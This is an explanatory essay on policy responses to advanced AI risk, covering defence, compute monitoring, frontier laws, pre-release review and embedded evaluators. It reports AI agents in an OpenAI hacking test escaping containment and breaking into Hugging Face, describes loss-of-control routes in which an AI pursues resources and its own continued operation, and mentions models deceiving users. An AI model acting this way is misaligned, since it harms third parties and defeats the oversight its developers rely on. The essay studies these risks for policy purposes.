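# Policy responses to the risks of advanced AI: defence, monitoring and coordination

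## The risks, the measures and the speed of AI progress

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, researchers and the companies have proposed many ways to keep these systems from doing large-scale harm, from better software security to an international ban. The proposals differ in what they would cost, whom they would bind and how long they would take. Timing matters more here than for most technologies because the systems change quickly.

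### How a frontier system comes about

To build an AI system, a developer needs computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms, the methods by which a program learns from the data. Compute is measured in operations (FLOP) or hours of chip use. During training, the developer runs the data through a very large network and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Scaling laws, which relate a system's general ability to the compute used to train it, make the result partly predictable. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws. Spending more on chips therefore increases capability fairly reliably. Governments can count chips because they are physical goods, but improvements in algorithms leave no such trace.

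Before releasing a new model, a company's staff test it and use it themselves, often for capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able rather than safer. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic had three unreleased models by the autumn of 2026 whose training had ended between July and October, and its researchers were already using such models to build the next ones. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this period. On release, a company can sell access and keep the parameters private, or it can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models trail the leading systems by some months, but nobody can recall one after it is published.

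### Three dangers and what the measures act on

Misuse is the easiest danger to picture. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey, lists malicious use first among four sources of risk, meaning that people use AI to cause large-scale devastation. The system does what its user asks, and the harm comes from the user's intent. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model that, in his account, showed that frontier models endanger computer security in finance and critical infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow.

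People could lose control of advanced AI even if no user intends harm. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes two ways this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. On the slow route, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer easily replace the machines that make them. On the fast route, AI capabilities jump, for instance when AI systems become good enough to develop more capable successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, or "full" recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. Neither route requires the AI to be malicious. Extra resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a badly specified goal would tend to pursue both, at people's expense if necessary.

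A race between developers makes both of these dangers worse. A company that spends three extra months on safety tests gives its rivals three months to catch up or move further ahead. If it expects them to skip the tests, it has a reason to skip them too, even if every company would prefer that all of them tested. States face the same problem with one another, but there is no court above them to enforce rules.

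The measures against these dangers fall into three groups, according to what they act on. Defence acts on the targets of harm. For example, engineers repair software and health agencies prepare for outbreaks, regardless of what the AI companies do. Monitoring acts on inputs and developers, for example by tracking chips, imposing legal duties on developers who use more than a certain amount of training compute, or placing outside assessors in the companies. Coordination acts on the incentives between rivals, through treaties or agreements to hold back together. Coordination needs monitoring, because rivals are more likely to cheat on a treaty that nobody can check. Monitoring in turn needs defence, because an early warning does little good if a society has no defences to use.

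Sotala and Yampolskiy's early survey of such ideas sorted them differently, into proposals for society, proposals for constraining an AGI from outside, and proposals for an internal design that would make it safe. Most of the measures in dispute today fall under the first group, which already included options from ignoring the issue to regulation to an outright ban. For the medium term, they counted regulation among the most promising options, along with confining an AGI and building one that only answers questions. But they wrote when many researchers expected AGI in twenty to a hundred years. That would give slow institutions time to act, but few of the people now arguing over policy would assume such a long timeline.

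### How fast capabilities grow

The 50% time horizon is the measure that comes up most often in this argument. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts.

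On METR's original chart, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), gave similar estimates of 4 to 4.5 months. On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but they "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

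Suppose the four-month figure holds. Over a period $t$, with a doubling time $d$, the horizon grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

A law that takes two years from first draft to entry into force gives $t = 24$ and $d = 4$, which means six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. If the best systems could complete eight-hour tasks half the time when drafting began, they would complete 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work, at the same success rate when the law took effect. Amodei also complains that Congress can take several years to act, and in June 2026 he feared that the first steps by policymakers were already at least a year behind.

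ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a legislator this matters less, because it would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. A 10% error in the doubling time compounds, and would change the estimated 64-fold growth over two years to anything from about 44-fold to about 102-fold. Even at the low end, a two-year law would be too slow. The doubling time itself could also be off if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

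The factor of 64 indicates how outdated a law's assumptions about the technology may be, but a system with 64 times the horizon is not 64 times as harmful. The harm depends largely on which tasks become possible, who can use the system and how well the targets are protected. A system that succeeds on half of its attempts may be good enough for a criminal who can retry cheaply and unnoticed, but it may be useless to the operator of a power grid.

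METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require people to work together, and METR (2026) warned in January that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught". Equal multiples of task length do not mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range the relation is close to regular, so the finding seems to cast more doubt on the early part of the chart than on the recent trend.

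The gap between checkable work and work that needs judgement is probably the more serious limitation. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can verify the answers. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research and of planning anything ambitious and harmful.

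### Evidence of acceleration, and how far forecasts differ

AI progress may be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, with a good deal of uncertainty. The result depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on the public models alone, one could argue that the rate had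 not changed apart from a single step.

Outsiders cannot check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also noted that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks and that progress in the earlier years may have been unusually slow. METR was right to give very little weight to staff reports that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, since those reports came from informal polls.

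OpenAI disclosed more detail and found a smaller effect. Its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 covers tasks from the company's own research. In October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing code for the systems that serve models to customers (25%). On a metric similar to METR's main one, OpenAI saw only a small increase in its rate of progress, as Mother Jones noted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The effect may differ between the two companies, but the evidence that outsiders can inspect points to the smaller one.

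On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's assessment was the main reason they moved their forecast earlier. Three months before, the group's most bullish member had given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029, and even his version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. A miss that large is a reason to update the forecast, but also a reason to be cautious about the model's next output.

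Later in November, the writer Naam took the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he argued that AI does far worse on messy real tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap widens every month. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts require. At low success rates, however, OpenAI's figures do not support him. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at those rates at least doubled in seven months. Progress on dependable work has been slower, and fully automating research would require a lot of such work.

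Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety circles place the extreme risks a few years away and regard talk of months as an outlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a superhuman AI researcher somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027. Because the timing is uncertain, he sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

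### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Mother Jones described the attack as an example of frontier models' tendency to put a good test score above their designers' wishes. Gebru and Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, had already argued in September, in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, that the year's hacking incidents were caused by poor security, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from the company to its product. Both accounts can be true, since weak containment made the escape possible and training led the agents to attempt it. But poor security calls for ordinary rules on liability and safe practice,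 while a tendency that comes from training raises doubts about whether to train stronger models at all.

The incident led many more people to consider slowing down AI development. OpenAI's safety work grew markedly faster afterwards, and some companies paused part of their work on new models. Amodei called on all frontier developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, The Indian Express reported, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. By early December Amodei had published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

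There are now five competing positions on which measures should come first. Advocates of defence want society to protect the likely targets of AI-enabled harm before dangerous capabilities spread. Advocates of supervised development would let companies keep building AI, monitored by outside assessors and subject to an authority that could block unsafe systems. Others would slow capability research to give safety work and institutions time to catch up. Supporters of an international ban want states to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, at least until someone can show how to control it. Those who put a national lead first argue that a country that holds back only hands the technology, and the power that comes with it, to its rivals.

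## The case for defence first

Advocates of defence begin with what it costs to train a model. The best model of each year costs more than the last, but once a level of performance exists, reproducing it soon becomes much cheaper. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Its training cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars or more in compute, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If the price kept falling at that rate, then after $t$ years it would be

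$$4.6 \text{ million} \times 10^{-t/2}$$

dollars, or about 46,000 dollars after four years. One vendor's claim is weak evidence for a general rate, but the direction is hardly in doubt. By 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

A state that wanted to keep a given capability out of dangerous hands would have to supervise more developers every year, including smaller ones, and eventually private individuals. Advocates of defence expect such a policy to fail. They would rather assume that dangerous capabilities will spread, and use the time before then to make society harder to harm.

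### How the argument developed

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was pessimistic about bans. He thought that in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, someone would evade a ban on a commercially valuable technology, and that for something like a self-replicating machine, a single violation could be fatal. But governments can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection comes first. In biology, for example, states would promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

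In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports putting defence first on the condition that protective technology does not depend on giving more power to a central authority. He calls his version d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he warns that if attack is easy, somebody may pose as everyone's protector and stay in power permanently. He adds that central authorities can be wrong, citing the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. For similar reasons, he rejects mass surveillance as a route to safety.

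Bernardi and colleagues made the general idea usable by officials by dividing the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps. "Societal adaptation" takes those two as given and acts on the other three. To protect against a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, states can deter the attempt by agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders, grid operators can repair flaws so that the attempt fails, and hospitals can install backup power so that fewer people die if it succeeds. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world, and the OECD has estimated that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

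In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, an AI policy researcher, considers how long society has to adapt to dangerous AI capabilities. She separates two kinds of policy target. A government that wants to know who is closest to building AGI can watch the few largest and most expensive systems. A government worried about AI that could help a novice hack the power grid has to focus on a fixed level of capability, which costs less to reach every year. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading system and its wide availability. Developers can lengthen the buffer by releasing open-weight equivalents later, and better forecasting lets defenders start before the capability exists. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological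 threats, and Toner took this as a sign that preparations should already have begun.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for the same priority on different grounds. They expect AI to change society roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They doubt that safeguards inside a model can be the main protection against misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster collecting passwords. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training still work because they act where the attack reaches its target. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general aim resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep functioning.

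### What they would slow down

These writers agree on defences far more than on slowing AI. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because he thought it could advise on policy and speed up defences against other technologies, and that people would have to face its dangers eventually. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would still count superintelligence as a protective technology. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban, like a door lock, can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone.

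Narayanan and Kapoor are the most opposed to restriction. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. They argue that if only a few models exist, one flaw can affect every product built on them, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. They still see some value in testing before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure.

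Toner and Bernardi's group both accept more delay. Toner supports holding back open equivalents of the newest models for months or years, but not indefinitely. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives gradually larger groups of users access to a new system. Both proposals delay the spread of a capability but let the company keep training its next model at full speed.

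Only Buterin describes a way to slow development itself, and he came to it reluctantly. By his own account, his first essay offered little more than vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. Critics in the AI safety community replied that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would be too soon for most of his defences to mature. He responded in his 2025 essay with two fallbacks.

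The first measure is legal liability. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what an AI system does. Since many users could never pay for a catastrophe, the companies that host or build the models would also be liable. More unusually, so would the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over in a catastrophic attack, which would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security. Liability for equipment owners would fall hardest on organisations with little money for security. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended now. Without funding for better security, liability might bankrupt a hospital after an attack while doing little to prevent the attack.

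If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer devices. But any one of the three bodies could halt all industrial AI by refusing to sign, and Buterin's philosophy is based on distrust of such central power. Buterin calls both fallbacks stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

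### Defences in computing

Early access for defenders directly uses the adaptation buffer. Before a company sells a new model, it gives the model to the people who maintain widely used software. They use it to search their code for flaws, then release fixes. By the time attackers have an equally capable model, the flaws it can find most easily should be gone. This works only if operators of the affected systems install the fixes promptly. Attackers can study a published fix to learn where the flaw was, so an operator who delays may be more exposed than before.

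Much of the search for software flaws is already automatic. A program called a fuzzer feeds enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs into software and records which ones make it crash. Google has added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. In automated repair, an AI system traces the crash to a fault in the code, proposes a correction, and reruns both the input that caused the crash and the software's existing tests. It discards the correction if either check fails. A correction that passes both checks may still be wrong, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

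Mathematical checking, known as formal verification, removes that limit. A programmer writes a precise statement of what the software must always do, for instance that it never reads memory outside its own area. If $P(x)$ means that the input $x$ is of the permitted kind, $f$ is the program and $Q$ is the required property, the claim to prove is

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

A proof-checking program then confirms, step by step, that the claim holds for every permitted input. A single 64-bit input has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, too many to test one by one. The proof covers only the stated property and assumes the hardware behaves as described. Specialists have usually needed a lot of time to write such proofs, so AI could help considerably. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since the checker rejects any step that does not follow.

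Some attacks will get through defences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends AI that monitors systems while they run. Developers train it on large records of ordinary activity and on known attack patterns such as phishing emails and card fraud. It learns what normal behaviour looks like, flags deviations, and can start to contain a threat before a person notices it. The operator has to decide how unusual something must be before the system reacts, because people will soon switch off a monitor that often blocks legitimate work.

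### Defences in biology

An attacker who has instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to intervene at those points. The clearest example is screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialised companies. Before making the DNA, companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches, a human reviews the order. AI could help to recognise a dangerous sequence that someone has altered to avoid a match. An attacker could still divide an order among several companies or find one that does not screen, so screening works much better if the rules cover every supplier.

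Wastewater gives early warning of an outbreak because infected people shed viral genetic material into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill. A laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for a few known viruses. Software then flags sequences whose share of the total keeps growing from one sample to the next, as the traces of a spreading infection would, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody has described before.

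Germicidal light and protective equipment reduce transmission whatever the pathogen is. Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria in the air. Conventional lamps shine across the upper part of a room, above people's heads, while newer lamps use shorter wavelengths that barely penetrate skin. Suppose that an infected person would infect $R$ others without precautions, and that the precautions prevent a fraction $c$ of those infections. The outbreak shrinks when

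$$R(1-c) < 1.$$

For $R = 3$, the precautions must prevent more than two thirds of infections. A combination of measures can achieve this. If lamps prevent half and masks prevent half of the remainder, each infected person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak dies out. Masks must be stockpiled beforehand, because factories cannot expand production fast enough once everyone wants them.

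A software company can release a fix within days, but fitting a country's public buildings with lamps and filters would take years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the buffer lasts only a few months, a government that waits for a dangerous model to appear will have time for very little beyond quick measures such as software fixes.

### Who pays

Protection of this kind is a public good, because people benefit whether or not they have paid. A wastewater laboratory, for example, protects everyone in the city, including those who did not contribute. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and gives each of $n$ people a benefit $b$. It is worth having if $nb > C$, but nobody will buy it alone unless $b > C$. Bostrom made the same point about countries, which bear the full cost of reducing a global risk but receive only a fraction of the benefit.

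Buterin adds a difficulty specific to d/acc. Open designs that nobody controls are hard to sell, so the projects he values most often lack a business model. He has worked on quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up small donations. If donors give $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ to a project, it receives

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2.$$

The formula rewards broad support. A hundred people who give one dollar each bring their project 10,000 dollars, while one person who gives a hundred dollars brings only that hundred, though in practice the organisers scale the amounts down to fit the pool. Buterin concedes that the formula tends to produce a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. His newer proposal, "deep funding", asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and uses competing AI models to extend their judgements to thousands of others.

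Governments could pay for defence, and some have begun to. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI runs a cybersecurity grant programme. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call both company schemes important but insufficient on their own. They want comparable help for schools, hospitals and power grids, including rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. The only congressional action they could point to was a letter in which some representatives urged better federal coordination on cyber risks.

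They attribute the neglect to the way American government works. Resilience requires legislation, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order. Restrictions also place the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find satisfying. National competition may be a more persuasive reason to spend on resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) makes resilience a core element of a competitive national AI strategy.

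### Whether defences only buy time

Critics object that every imperfect defence eventually fails against a stronger attacker. People usually repair a technology's harms after seeing them, but Bostrom considered this kind of trial and error futile where a single failure could be final. The journalist Derek Thompson adds that AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, which would leave defenders with no forecast to act on.

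Buterin replies that liability and the hardware pause are the measures that gain time, and that the time is for building better defences. This is convincing for some defences. A correct proof about a program stays correct when attackers get a better model, and a lamp that destroys viruses works regardless of who designed the viruses. Automated bug-finding is more fragile, because defenders have to stay ahead of attackers indefinitely. Masks, backup power and clean air also help against surprise attacks, because people can prepare them without predicting the particular attack.

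The reply is much weaker for loss of control than for human misuse. Toner expressly excludes loss of control from her argument, and she doubts that society could cope with several new threats within a few years even if all of them came from misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect hardened infrastructure to protect against a misaligned AI too, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, and they consider a catastrophe of that kind speculative. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the category of speculative risk and the claim that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. Better security and cleaner air would make a takeover harder, but nobody has shown that they would stop a system far more capable than the people who put these defences in place.

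### Defensive research that helps attackers

A model that finds security flaws can help intruders as well as defenders. Nielsen shows that older technologies have the same ambiguity. A country that feels safe behind a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it for his own side. If funders cannot tell which technologies are protective, they may fund ones that increase the danger they hoped to reduce.

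Narayanan and Kapoor reply by pointing to fuzzers, which were free to everyone and found flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and can repair what they find. They argue that keeping AI away from defenders would help only the adversaries who train their own. But they admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

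Nielsen suggests that independent assessors should regularly re-examine what counts as protective, which seems sensible for AI tools but probably unnecessary for masks. Much of the defensive programme involves no AI research, so the objection does not apply to that part. The objection is strongest against early access, which requires a company to build the more dangerous model first and protect it from theft while the defenders work.

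## The case for supervised development

Under early access, a company holds a dangerous model while defenders prepare, and outsiders have little more than the company's word that it handles the model safely. Supporters of supervised development want to replace that trust with checks. Companies could keep building more capable AI as long as outsiders can see what they build and an authority can stop a model that turns out to be unsafe.

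### Rules tied to evidence

The main attraction of supervised development is that it places fewer limits on harmless models. Nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be, so a rule strict enough for the worst case would also hold back many models that pose no danger. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, worried that premature rules could be badly designed, but also that a mature science of AI risk might take decades. He favoured if-then commitments, in which a company states in advance what it will do if a model shows a certain ability. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must protect it against theft and misuse before going further. If no model ever reaches that level, the company has to do little more than run the tests.

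Karnofsky accepted that early commitments would be vague, and asked critics to look at how often companies revise them. That was reasonable for voluntary promises in 2024, but a regulator can hardly enforce a vague promise. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply the same idea to government. Each measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. Stronger measures would follow only after a threshold set in advance is crossed.

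A rough calculation shows what the approach depends on. Let $C$ be the cost of restricting a model, $t$ the cost of testing it and $q$ the chance that the tests raise an alarm. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $m$ the share of dangerous models that the tests miss, and $H$ the harm that one of them would do. If restriction always prevents the harm, testing first is better than restricting every model when

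$$t + qC + pmH < C.$$

With the invented values $C = 100$, $t = 2$ and $q = 0.1$, testing first saves 88 per model, before counting any harm. If one model in a hundred is dangerous and would do harm of 100,000, testing first is worthwhile only if $m$, the share of dangerous models that the tests miss, is below 8.8%. Several objections to supervision are reasons to think that $m$ is much higher.

### One model from training to release

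Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

European and Californian law both set compute thresholds, so duties apply to a model trained above them before anyone knows what it can do. Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can calculate it in advance, but any fixed threshold gradually becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

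The developer then assesses the risk by testing whether the model can do things such as break into a protected network. It chooses safeguards and writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside testers repeat part of this work with their own methods. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual guardrails and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A tester who sees only the guarded version learns little about what an attacker could do after bypassing the guardrails. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

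Next, the developer publishes its results, sends the authorities whatever is too sensitive to publish, and later reports serious incidents. An auditor then checks the company's claims, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The first level roughly matches today's limited testing, and the fourth would be reliable enough to support a treaty between states, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage expects insurers and large customers to demand audits even if governments do not.

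At the last step, an authority decides whether the company may release the model. Few laws provide for this.

### What exists now

| Instrument | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Penalties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those presumed to pose systemic risk (above $10^{25}$ FLOP) | Documentation; for the stricter group also risk assessment, adversarial testing, security and incident reports | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
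| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework, reports at release, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Public safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
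| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls on models in training and in use | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026; team and auditor by 31 December; minimum controls and board review by 31 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an audit. California addressed audits in separate laws in 2026, and Illinois has its own frontier measure, SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes building a national framework on what the state laws have in common and strengthening CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's five principles for legislation are also meant as a minimum.

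All three laws in the table rely mainly on disclosure. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but none of the laws requires a company to get official approval before release. The disclosure rules also have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI systems better than the models underneath them, so an incident without physical damage may not trigger a report. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Most companies will probably follow the guidelines because the Commission is the only enforcer, but the requirement would be firmer if it were written into the Act.

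The accord's written terms are much weaker. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it names no supervising agency or auditors and sets no technical standards for what auditors must test. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The dates in the table come from a follow-up meeting on 3 December, which CNA reported, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board review date. Still, Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a signatory that breaks its public promise. That would punish the company afterwards, but it would not give anyone a way to hold back a dangerous model.

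### The power to stop a model

The American government has already restricted access to some AI models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The White House planned to keep the framework secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two interventions in the eight weeks after the order, a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

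Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI strategy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary programme had become a licensing system whose requirements not even the officials running it knew. Officials with no standard to apply have little reason to grant approval. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds that a president could use a power without defined limits to punish a company for models the president finds "too woke".

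De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle and would fix the procedure. For decades, export rules on encryption set public limits on key length, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to their products. Officials kept their assessment methods classified. The same division would suit AI, with public thresholds for review, secret test questions and a fixed deadline for the decision.

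Ball would have private bodies do most of the verification. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one licensing agency could cover every risk of a general-purpose technology or withstand the political pressure on it. This is a good argument against a broad licence, but a less convincing one against an agency that could block a model only for a few published reasons, such as serious help with biological weapons. The summer's shutdown shows that a government can act within days once it has decided to, but agreeing on the criteria takes much longer.

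### What embedded evaluators can see

Until recently, outside testers usually received the version of a model that the company was about to release. The problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught it. Such tests also reveal little about the company, such as whether its monitors cover all uses of a model or what staff do after an alarm.

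An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic expects such evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). If a model deceives its users, an outside tester can usually establish only that the behaviour exists. An embedded evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints can also find out roughly when it appeared and which training tasks rewarded it.

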